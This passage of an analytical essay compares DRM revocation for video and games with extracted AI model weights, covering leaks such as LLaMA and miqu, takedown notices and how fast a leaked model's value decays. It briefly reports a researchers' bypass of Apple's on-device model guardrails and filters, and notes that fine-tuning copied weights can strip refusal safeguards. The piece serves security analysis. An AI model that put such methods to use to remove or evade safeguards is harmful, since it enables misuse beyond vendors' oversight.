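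The recent intervals are close to the ninety days' notice that delayed AACS LA in 2007, even though Google does not have to press discs. They also understate how long a flaw is open to attack, because they begin when Google releases the new module, after someone has found the flaw and Google has fixed it. An attacker who had extracted the old module's secrets could in principle keep using them until the revocation date.

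Still, Google completed the cycle three times between August 2024 and January 2026. It could do so because it controls both the module and the means of updating it.

Among other devices, Google revokes individual units every day and, since March 2023, has revoked or downgraded whole series on the fourth Tuesday of each month. An attacker who uses the secrets of a single phone may therefore lose access within days of being identified, but one who exploits a flaw in an entire series may keep it for another month.

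Streaming services can override a revocation. The module released in August 2024 did not run on Windows 7 or 8, so a service that wanted to keep customers on those systems had to accept the old, revoked module. Axinom told such services that doing so meant acknowledging the risk of losing content through a module with known vulnerabilities.

### Streaming to discontinued phones

It is harder to find out how many services enforce revocation, because neither Google nor the services publish figures. *WideLeak*, a 2022 paper by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, tested ten Android streaming apps, chosen based on popularity and a list of Widevine's clients. The apps were Netflix, Disney+, Amazon Prime Video, Hulu, HBO Max, Starz, myCANAL, Showtime, OCS and Salto.

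The team installed the apps on a Nexus 5, a phone from 2013 that had received its last Android version years earlier. It ran Widevine 3.1.0, when the current version was 15.0, and had no hardware protection for keys or video. The team logged in with valid accounts, tried to play protected titles, and monitored the calls between the apps and Widevine.

Seven of the ten services played video on the phone. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to set up Widevine on it, so the phone received no content keys. The researchers concluded that many services cared more about reaching customers than about enforcing Google's revocation rules.

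They then extracted the phone's device key and used it to recover unprotected video from six of the seven services. Amazon was the exception, because its app used its own built-in version of Widevine on phones without hardware protection. The best picture quality they obtained was 960 by 540 pixels, below high definition. But each service gave all its subscribers the same content keys at a given quality, so a key obtained with one old phone could decrypt every subscriber's copy at that quality.

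Google treated the report as a top priority and patched the flaw, but the patch could not help phones that no longer received updates. Patat and colleagues saw no alternative to strict revocation for those phones. They tested only ten apps on one model of phone, around 2021, but found that several of the largest services served a device that Google's rules called on them to refuse.

Google began revoking device series monthly after the study, but services can still override the revocations, and it is unclear how many now block old phones. Protection has improved on newer computers. Axinom's *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows* reports that Chrome 142, released in October 2025, can use Microsoft's PlayReady at Security Level 3000 (SL3000), which uses hardware to protect keys and video. Previously, only Microsoft's Edge browser offered this on Windows. Chrome's SL3000 support requires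 Windows 11 and a suitable processor and graphics chip, so services must still offer everyone else a less secure alternative.

### The PlayReady leaks

SL3000 had its own leak a few months earlier. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy and copyright, reported on 30 July 2025 that PlayReady certificates, including some for SL3000, had appeared online. A PlayReady client identifies itself to a licence server with its certificate and matching private keys. SL3000 protects the most valuable versions of films, including those in 4K, so pirates might be able to use the leaked material to decrypt and redistribute them.

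Microsoft sent GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, a takedown notice for the SL3000 certificates. TorrentFreak took this as confirmation that the certificates were genuine. A week later, Red Hot Cyber reported that the original source of the leak was still unknown.

A takedown notice removes material from one website, but it has no effect on copies elsewhere and does not stop licence servers from accepting the certificates. Microsoft has to revoke the certificates to stop that. In *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025), Adam Gowdiak, founder of the security research company Security Explorations, wrote that Microsoft had taken nearly two years to revoke an earlier identity that his company had fully compromised.

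That identity belonged to a set-top box of the television provider Canal+. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* describes how the researchers used it in 2022 to show that mass piracy of the provider's films was possible. They notified Microsoft, which agreed to treat the certificate as compromised, but it was not revoked until 12 August 2024.

The researchers regained access in less than an hour by replacing the revoked identity with one from a Windows 10 computer. The Canal+ service accepted it, even though the service was meant for set-top boxes. The certificates for both identities led back to the same root key, which PlayReady servers trust for all kinds of devices. Attackers could therefore choose from hundreds of millions of Windows identities, so revoking any one of them would achieve very little.

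New identities may also be easy to obtain. Security Explorations found no apparent limit on how many identities a client could request from Microsoft's activation server, which did not fully check the identity of the requesting computer. In Felten and Halderman's model, Microsoft took two years to revoke a device, and attackers could replace it within an hour.

Like the certificates, a content key on Canal+ stayed valid for too long. One film had the same key on 21 March and 11 May 2024, although its licence was supposed to last a month. A pirate who obtained the key in March could still have used it in May without contacting a licence server. A weakness the researchers had announced in 2024 was still present in Windows 10 when they last tested it, on the day Microsoft ended regular support in October 2025.

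Security Explorations has an interest in presenting PlayReady as insecure. It had hoped to sell its research to Microsoft and complained at length when Microsoft did not want to negotiate. But its account of the revocation is specific, and it gave Microsoft its full technical material two weeks before publishing its findings in December 2024. Microsoft does not accept the whole diagnosis. Security Explorations regards the lack of client authentication on licence servers as the core of the problem, but Microsoft had earlier judged that this was not a bug.

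### Sales of cracked games

If protection always fails in the end, a publisher needs to know what a few weeks of it are worth. The best measurements come from PC games that use Denuvo, a program that publishers build into their games to prevent copying. A crack is a modified version of a game, or a patch for it, that gets past the protection. Attackers have usually had to crack each game separately, so a new release is protected even if earlier games have been cracked, and the publisher doesn't have to revoke any keys.

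The economist William Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. Because publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, he estimated relative sales from the number of new Steam user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He then compared games that had been cracked with games that had not, at the same number of weeks after release.

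The sales comparison would be misleading if attackers cracked the most popular games first. Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that Volckmann found more expensive and better-reviewed games were not cracked any sooner. The timing of a crack was therefore close enough to random for him to treat the difference in sales as an effect of the crack.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its protection intact. The loss was about 5% for a crack after six weeks and close to zero after twelve, when most games were earning so little that further protection hardly mattered. Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove Denuvo at that point, which might win over some customers who dislike it.

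These figures give an estimate of *L*. If the loss from a crack declines exponentially with the game's age, a fall from 20% to 5% in six weeks implies a time constant of 6/ln 4, or about 4.3 weeks. The same curve gives a 1.2% loss for a crack at twelve weeks, which fits the third figure. With so few points this is only a rough fit, but it suggests that a game's commercial life is about a month.

Under Felten and Halderman's formula, a publisher keeps half of the protection value, or about 10% of a game's revenue, if attackers take 4.3 weeks on average to crack the game. If they take twelve weeks, the publisher keeps nearly three quarters, or about 15% of revenue. Temporary protection can therefore be worth a lot of money, even if it always fails within months.

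The study measures the cost of a crack, which is not quite the same as the benefit of Denuvo. Publishers pay for the software, and some people refuse to buy games that contain it. Those lost sales affect both the cracked and the uncracked games in the sample, so Volckmann's comparison can't detect them. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect substitutes for revenue because, for example, they don't record discounts.

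Denuvo has since faced a class break. A group of pirates developed bypasses that use a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, and applied them to dozens of games. If such a method works on a new game at release, *C* is close to zero and the publisher loses the valuable first weeks as well.

Denuvo has also taken legal action. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported on 18 September that the company was suing a person known as voices38, whose patches attack Denuvo's checks directly. Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the hypervisor group had apparently shut down after a member expressed concern about legal action. Lawsuits can increase the time it takes to break future games by driving skilled attackers away,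 but they don't affect cracked copies that people have already downloaded.

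## Why extracted weights cannot be recalled

A model vendor cannot recall stolen weights, just as a studio cannot recall a stolen film. When AACS LA revoked the leaked keys in 2007, anyone who had already decrypted a disc kept the film.

Revocation helps a studio protect the films it hasn't released yet, which will bring in much of its income. But much of a model vendor's value lies in a single file that is already on its customers' devices.

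### What the owner still has to release

Felten and Halderman's model can put numbers on this. Suppose a studio releases one film a month, each with the same protection value and a commercial life *L* of four months. At any moment, the newest film has nearly all its value left and the older ones have less. If *t* is a film's age in months, the value left in all the existing films together is

∫₀^∞ e^(−*t*/*L*) d*t* = *L*

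or about four films' worth. An attacker who breaks a player can destroy no more than that, provided AACS LA revokes the key before the next release. Over the following five years the studio will release another 60 films, so the break costs it 4/64 of the total, or about 6%.

In general, an owner who looks *T* months ahead loses a share of *L*/(*L* + *T*). A vendor that has shipped one model and plans no successor has a *T* of zero, so it loses 100%. A studio that had made only one film, or one facing a class break it couldn't repair, would be in the same position.

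Most model vendors plan successors, but someone with a copy of last year's model can keep using it for most of the same tasks, whereas someone with a pirated copy of last month's film still has to buy or steal this month's. A successor model therefore restores only part of the lost value, and how much depends on how quickly the old model becomes obsolete.

### What a copied model makes possible

A copied model, unlike a pirated film, can keep producing new text, images or predictions for as long as someone pays for the hardware and electricity to run it. The vendor receives no payment and has no record of what people do with the copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of a customer who uses it for fraud, but it cannot cut off someone who has a copy of the weights.

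People can also make other models from a copy. They can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), merge it with other models by combining their weights, or use its answers to train a different model. Each result is a new file, so a hosting site that looks for exact duplicates of the leaked one will miss it.

Further training can also remove safeguards. Vendors train their models to refuse certain requests, but that behaviour depends on the weights, which anyone who holds a copy can change. Some vendors check a model's inputs and outputs with filters, but these are separate programs that a copy of the weights doesn't include.

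Apple protects its language model with internal guardrails and separate filters. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes how researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, got past both in 76% of tests on 100 random prompts. They estimated that between 100,000 and a million people were using apps that the attack could affect. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, so anyone who installed the update got the fix. An extracted copy of the model on someone else's computer would have had neither the filters nor the update.

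A person who took a copy of the weights to misuse them loses nothing by missing a fix. Missing one matters more to the customers of a third party that has built a product on the copy, because they may not know where the model came from or that its vendor has found a fault in it.

A copy can also cause problems for people who use the original. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected the small models that Apple ships for tasks such as filtering spam and predicting battery use. Because they had the files, they could run more than 80,000 tests with altered inputs without sending any of them to Apple. For one text-message filter, changes invisible to a reader altered the result for 13 of 20 test messages. Copies of the filter from an iPhone system, an iPad system and a virtual iPhone gave the same results because the files were identical.

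An attacker can look for weaknesses in a private copy and then use them against everyone who has the same model. A pirated film poses no comparable risk to people who watch the film on a legitimate disc.

### How exposed the weights on devices are

The difficulty of extraction varies widely, even among models from one company. Agyemang and colleagues gathered 1,137 model files from six Apple system images, an iPhone X and a virtual iPhone on which they had lifted Apple's restrictions. In 368 of them (32%), they found learned parameters that anyone with the file could read, without any encryption that their software recognised. Apple distributes the system images publicly, so an attacker could obtain many of these models without access to a phone. The team also converted 155 compiled models into a form that Apple's public developer tools can load and run.

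The count of 368 includes many duplicates, because Apple often ships the same file on several platforms. It also rests partly on a weak test. The team's software sampled values from each weight file and checked whether they looked like ordinary decimal numbers. In 43 of the 281 weight files that passed, all the sampled values were the same, so the sample is little evidence of what those files contain. Without those 43, the total of readable weights falls from 370 to 177 mebibytes.

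But Apple had not protected the other two thirds. The automatic test could not interpret 366 of the 687 weight files in the collection, so the team read those with programs written for their particular formats. They found four storage formats in all, each holding plain numbers with at most a short index in front.

Some of these models also stay in use for a long time. On an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, four of the six text-message filter files were identical to files in iOS 26.1. An attacker who had copied those four files from the older system would also have had the versions in iOS 26.1.

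The census covers models for narrow tasks and not Apple's language model, which seems to be better protected. As far as RSAC's researchers could determine, users and apps cannot directly read the language model's decrypted weights and can only send it requests through Apple's software. However, the researchers were trying to manipulate the model's answers and did not describe an attempt to extract it. An attacker with full control of a device might get further than an ordinary app.

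*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published attacks and defences for models in Android apps and tried to reproduce a selection of them. A 2019 survey had extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps and found that only 19% of them were encrypted. A later survey by Sun and colleagues found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection, depending on the app store. Their memory-reading tool could recover models that an app had encrypted three times.

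Nayan and colleagues concluded that attacks on a running device are hard to carry out on a large scale. The attacker has to get each app to start its model, which may require an account or some luck, and has to know how the machine learning software arranges weights in memory. Even then, the copy may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what inputs the model expects or what its outputs mean. They judged ordinary encryption highly effective against mass extraction.

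This protects the thousands of small models in an app store better than a single famous one. An attacker who wants Apple's language model has to succeed on only one device and can then share the weights with everybody else. Attackers also need to work out the model's inputs and outputs only once. The security of a widely distributed model therefore depends on how much effort extraction takes for the most capable attacker who is willing to share the weights.

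### Gemini Nano

Extracting Gemini Nano seems to have taken little effort. In 2024, someone copied the model from a test version of Chrome and posted it on Hugging Face under the heading *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. The uploader described no decryption, and the file could run on software that Google publishes for developers. The uploader disclaimed ownership of the model and linked to Google's acceptable use policy.

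The page was still online in July 2026, about two years later. Google can replace the model on Chrome users' computers whenever it chooses, but that does not affect the posted copy. Hugging Face does not track the posted copy's downloads, so the number of people who have used it is hard to estimate.

It is also unclear whether Google ever asked for the copy's removal. The company may not have cared much, since it was preparing to give the model to anyone with a suitable computer. The copy let people run Gemini Nano outside Chrome and free of Google's controls, but most of them could have used the model without it.

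### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

The three best-documented leaks of recent years show what can happen after weights are extracted from a consumer device, even though none of them started on one. People can do the same things with leaked weights regardless of how the leak happened.

In autumn 2022, weights and code belonging to Anlatan, the developer of the online story and image generator NovelAI, leaked onto the internet. Anlatan responded with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to take material down. A discussion on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes notices that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about online notebooks that people were using to distribute the leaked weights. These notebooks are documents that run code on Google's computers.

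On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a notice naming one repository and 23 copies made by other users. The repository contained some of the company's server code and linked to the leaked software. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had found the same user distributing its model and code.

The leak also seems to have spread to other models. The Hugging Face discussion began when a user accused Anything V3.0, an image model, of infringing Anlatan's copyright. Another user told the model's author to ignore the accusation because Anlatan had sent no notice. The original weights also remained available. In September 2025, almost three years after the leak, Hugging Face still hosted a 4.27 GB file labeled "NovelAI Leak", which SurpassHR had posted in *ModelBackup* about two years earlier.

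By then NovelAI had voluntarily released a model, *nai-anime-v1-full*, whose files date from August 2024. The company describes it as its oldest model for anime images and allows research and personal use of the weights. If this is the model that leaked, as seems likely, private users no longer had much reason to look for an unauthorised copy.

Meta lost control of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, even faster. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to the whole package, which contained four versions with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters.

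The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to those who want it. Removing the file from a website doesn't stop the sharing, because the copies are on the participants' computers. CyberScoop reported that several such links soon circulated, and that someone had proposed adding one to Meta's GitHub page.

Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for its removal. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asserted copyright in LLaMA and named one repository, llama-dl, which helped people download the model. GitHub acted against 403 repositories in response. Normally a copyright owner has to list each copy of a repository, as Anlatan had done, but GitHub accepted Meta's statement that most or all of the copies infringed to the same extent.

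This made no visible difference to LLaMA's availability. In June, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, quoted a letter in which the two senators described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". The next month, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download after accepting the licence.

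A model that the French company Mistral had built from Llama 2 leaked in January 2024. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that a user called Miqu Dev posted "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. Early testers found it at least as good as Mistral's best open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it.

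Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed the leak. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He called miqu an old model and said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may have helped Mistral trace it. He proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page, with the comment "Might consider attribution", rather than requesting the copy's removal. More than a year later, the three files that miqudev had uploaded to *miqu-1-70b* were still there.

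Only quantized versions of miqu leaked, the largest 48.8 GB, or about 5.6 bits per parameter, but other people were still able to build on them. One user converted the weights back to a 16-bit format, which doesn't recover the lost precision but makes them easier to modify. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram then combined three overlapping runs of 40 layers from the 80-layer model into one with 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters.

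Wolfram's model was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak. It had only 28 downloads in the previous month, although that figure covers just one file format of one derivative. Wolfram recommended Mistral's newer official models as better.

In 2026, two widely reported leaks at AI companies involved program code. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to publish them unless it found a buyer. Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit and said that its core systems were unaffected.

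OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Code is as hard to recall as weights, but Claude Code relies on models that run on servers, so the leak did not give anyone a copy of Claude.

### What takedown notices achieve

Websites have a strong reason to comply with takedown notices. Under American law, a single claim of copyright infringement can cost up to $150,000 in damages. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that a site that hosts other people's material avoids this liability if it follows the notice-and-takedown rules. A user can dispute a notice, and the copyright owner may then have to sue to keep the material offline. Many users won't risk a lawsuit over a file they did not create.

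However, this protection applies to sites that host material for others. A notice to GitHub doesn't oblige people to delete the weights from their own computers, and a copyright owner who wants to stop a BitTorrent download has to deal with many individuals in different countries. The notices to GitHub over NovelAI and LLaMA mostly targeted repositories that told people where to find the weights or helped to download them, and did not target the main copies.

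Removing links to leaked weights still helps. A skilled person will find another link, but a casual user may give up, or may worry that an unfamiliar copy contains malware. The reader who defended the broken protection on DVDs made much the same argument. A model on a popular hosting site is very easy to find, so getting it removed from there may be the most useful thing a vendor can do.

The effect on availability seems modest, though. Anlatan sent notices and Mistral did not, yet Hugging Face hosted a copy or a derivative of each company's model more than two years after it leaked. Two cases can't show that the notices made no difference. They may have led the larger sites to remove many copies, and nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

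Legal risk probably influences companies more than individuals. A business that sells a product built on stolen weights has assets and customers, and a court can identify it. In May 2026, Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* described a derivative of miqu as suitable only for personal use and strongly discouraged commercial or public deployment. But Featherless, a hosting service, listed the model anyway.

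The legal basis for recalling weights is also open to dispute. Meta and Anlatan both claimed copyright in their models. wolfram argued that nobody owns a copyright in weights because a machine produces them, so anyone who has the files may use them. If courts accepted this, a vendor would have to rely on other grounds, such as breach of contract by whoever leaked the model. Those are harder to use against a stranger who downloaded it later.

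### Whether guarding weights is pointless

Some people conclude that vendors should stop trying to protect model weights. The security engineer Alec Muffett expects protecting the most advanced models to become less important as they become more capable. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a response to a report by the research organisation RAND that argued the opposite, cites earlier attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films.

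The essay is mainly about Unix, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. Programmers copied and hoarded the code from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, a free alternative, could replace Unix for many purposes. Most commercial versions of Unix then disappeared or survived only in niches. Muffett concludes that technology companies do best by giving their work away and staying ahead through innovation, and that those that rely on regulation to protect their lead will lose it.

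Muffett thinks AI is moving along the same path much faster. Less than two years after the leak of LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion on $1,500 computers. The later history of the leaked models gives this view some support. NovelAI published an old model, Meta made LLaMA's successor freely available, and Mistral responded only with a joke about attribution.

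But the Unix example shows that a secret can keep its commercial value after it leaks. By Muffett's own dates, Unix remained proprietary for about twenty years while copies of its source code circulated. A free system written by other people finally ended its dominance. An openly released model of similar quality may likewise damage a vendor's business more than a leaked copy of the vendor's own model, because other companies hesitate to use the leaked copy.

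Muffett's argument is mainly about competition, and it is less convincing for models that vendors restrict because they could be dangerous. The OECD summary also reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unprecedented ability to find flaws in software, because it feared misuse. If attackers get such a model a few months later than defenders, the defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws, even if someone else eventually releases an equally capable model to everyone.

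The value of such a delay is hard to estimate. Volckmann could use game sales, but a similar estimate for a dangerous model would have to count attacks that did not happen. The value also depends on whether defenders use the time well and how soon a rival publishes something comparable.

Muffett accepts RAND's recommendations as good security practice for ordinary company secrets. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access. A vendor can do this with a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not with an on-device model, because it has to put a copy on every customer's device.

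Muffett's conclusion therefore fits on-device models better than the advanced models that RAND had in mind. On-device models are small enough to run on a phone, and openly released models can often do similar work. But a vendor that regards an on-device model as dangerous has to decide before it ships the weights whether to restrict access, because it can't restrict copies that people have already extracted.

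## How fast a leaked model loses its value

Copies of NovelAI's and Mistral's leaked models were still online years later. A leaked copy keeps all its abilities, but it can become worthless to a thief once anyone can download a better model for free.

### Capability, commercial advantage and extra harm

A leaked model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone runs it, doesn't decline, because the weights are fixed. It can even increase if people train the copy further or run it on faster hardware. The leaked copy does become outdated, but so does the vendor's own copy of the same model. A filter trained on this year's scam messages will probably catch fewer of the scams written in two years' time, and a language model's training data contains nothing about later events.

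A model's commercial advantage is how much more it is worth than the best alternative anyone can obtain, and it shrinks as the alternatives improve. The commercial life, *L*, is the time constant of that decline, as for films and games.

Extra harm is the harm people can do with the leaked copy that they couldn't do with freely available models. It may be zero from the first day or last for years.

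Suppose a model scores 60 on a test when it leaks, while the best free model scores 50 and the best free score rises by 20 points a year. After six months, the best free model also scores 60. The leaked model can still do everything it could do before, but it no longer has an advantage, so it no longer enables extra harm, provided that the test measures the skill that makes the model dangerous.

### What the same performance costs

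One way to estimate *L* is to measure how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the AI research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

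If a stolen copy is worth what its holder would otherwise have paid for the same performance, its value falls as fast as the price of that performance. A price that falls by a factor of *f* each year has a time constant of 1/ln *f* years, which is 0.39 years, or 4.7 months, for a factor of 13.

The decline was fastest, at 75-fold a year, for performance that had just become possible, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. These rates correspond to time constants of 2.8 and 7.8 months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. Phone models mostly do things that large models could do some time ago, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for them.

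Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market prices. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in price may come from investor subsidies. Cheap alternatives make a stolen model less valuable whether or not they are subsidized, but if the subsidies ended and prices rose, an old copy would regain some of its value.

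The estimated rate of decline also depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two sets of mathematics problems, on which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. These rates correspond to time constants of just under four months and just over ten months.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated that the price per token (a short piece of text) for a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale gave annual declines of 29% to 59%, which correspond to time constants of 13 to 35 months. The data did not establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

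The two studies disagree so strongly mainly because they track different prices. Roodman and Bye follow whichever model is cheapest for a given score, whereas Zhu estimates how price relates to capability across all the models on sale. Someone willing to run stolen weights can presumably also switch to the cheapest model, so Roodman and Bye's faster rate seems more relevant to them. Zhu's figure may better fit a business that stays with a supplier it knows.

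Zhu also found that the decline came in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the price data in those months. There was no measurable decline from January to July 2026. A smooth curve can therefore describe the average of many models fairly well but be a poor forecast for any one of them, since a particular model may keep its value for months and then lose most of it in a day.

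### How soon free models catch up

A thief can also avoid paying by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model came out. This lag was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other leading open models since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

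Raschka could only count closed models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, in which case the true lag is longer.

Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This test favoured the open models because it counted them as caught up if they were not significantly worse. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on that index since September 2024. At that pace, closing the gap would take about seven months, which supports the stricter result.

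Other measurements vary:

- Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete.
- *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it had ranged from 2.2 months to 9.8, with the widest gap in December 2024.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private.

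The difference between public and private test results suggests that some open models score higher on public tests partly because they were prepared for them. If so, a user with a real task would wait longer for an equally capable free model than the headline figures suggest.

These lags can be converted into values of *L* by comparing areas under the curve of a model's remaining advantage. For an exponential decline, the area is *L*. If a free equivalent appears after *T* months, the area is *T*/2 when the advantage shrinks in a straight line until then, and *T* when the model keeps its full advantage until then. A lag of six months therefore corresponds to an *L* of three to six months.

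### Models that fit on one device

The best open models are far too large for a phone. For a closer comparison, Epoch AI in August 2025 examined open models that run on a single gaming graphics card that costs less than $2,500. They matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. It has since updated its other estimates, but *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, shows no newer version of this estimate through October 2026.

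Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4.2 billion parameters, is the one model in the data that is about the right size for a phone. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025. The first leading closed model in the data to do as well was OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, about 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, Hunyuan-4B scored 52%. Claude 3 Opus had passed that level in February 2024, a lag of about 17 months. Small models have less room for facts, which may explain why the lag is longer on MMLU-Pro.

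A vendor's phone model competes most directly with open models of its own size, and these have improved quickly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 30% on GPQA Diamond and 41% on MMLU-Pro in April 2024. An open model of almost the same size from DeepSeek scored 61% and 74% in May 2025, just over 13 months later. Part of this gain came from training models to reason at length before they answer. This makes them slower, which is a drawback on a phone.

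Users may notice less difference between a model and its successor than the tests suggest. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B, released three months later, scored 48%. But on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the older model had 1,225 points and the newer one 1,215. Anyone with a copy of the older model had little reason to replace it for ordinary conversation.

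### How long old models stay in use

Usage data would be the most direct evidence of a model's commercial life, but little public data shows how many people keep using a model after its successor appears. Prices are available, but they are indirect evidence because they don't show how many customers still pay them. In Zhu's data, the price of models that stayed on sale fell by only about 7% a year, although newer models offered more capability at similar prices. Vendors evidently felt little pressure to discount their old models.

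The leaks and copies described earlier suggest that some models lose their value faster than others. The derivative of Mistral's leaked model had few downloads by 2026, while some of Apple's text-message filters were the same in old and recent versions of iOS. Hobbyists can switch language models in an afternoon, but a phone's built-in spam filter stays until the manufacturer replaces it, and the manufacturer has no reason to do that as long as the filter works.

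Some customers also keep paying for the best closed models after cheaper ones have become good enough for most tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes a market balanced between the value of the most intelligent model and very large savings on any task that an open model can do. According to the newsletter, closed models continually make new, more valuable tasks possible. But a leaked model doesn't keep doing this unless someone continues to train it. Epoch AI similarly concluded from the graphics-card data that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

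### An estimate for a phone model

The table converts the main results into values of *L*. For the lags, the lower value applies if the advantage shrinks at a constant rate, and the higher value applies if the full advantage lasts until a free equivalent appears.

| Evidence | Finding | Implied *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | The lowest cost of a given score falls 4.7-fold to 75-fold a year | 3–8 months |
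| Zhu | The general price of a given capability falls 29–59% a year | 13–35 months |
| Raschka | Leading open models come out 64–175 days behind | 1–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models are 8–10 months behind on private tests | 4–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models on one graphics card are 6–12 months behind | 3–12 months |
| Hunyuan-4B, from the same data | An open model near phone size is 11–17 months behind | 5–17 months |

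For a general-purpose model small enough for a phone, an *L* between three months and a year fits most of this evidence, and six months is a reasonable single guess. After one year, a copy keeps 2% of its commercial advantage if *L* is three months, 14% if it is six months, and 37% if it is twelve months. With an *L* of six months, the copy keeps 2% after two years.

The last row of the table is best read as an upper limit. Even if a phone model equalled the best server models at release, a free model of the same size would probably match it within 11 to 17 months. Real phone models start well below that level, so free models should match them sooner.

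The range is a judgement, not a statistical confidence interval. Nearly all the data come from models that run on servers or gaming computers, and they measure test scores rather than what users would pay. Some phone models will fall outside the range. Gemini Nano 4, which Google builds on the openly released Gemma 4, is an obvious candidate to fall below it. A stolen copy offers only what Google added to Gemma 4, so its advantage may be close to zero from the start. At the high end, Zhu's results allow for an *L* of two years or more if customers are slow to switch.

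A leaked narrow model could also keep its value much longer, since the figures for open models describe general abilities that many developers want to reproduce. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. If the only good model for such a task leaked, nobody could use the average lag to predict when a free equivalent would be published.

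*L* also describes the model's value rather than the vendor's loss. A phone maker uses its model to help sell phones, and it may not lose any sales when a stranger runs a copy on a laptop. A company that sells the model itself has more to lose from the same leak.

### Extra harm depends on the comparison

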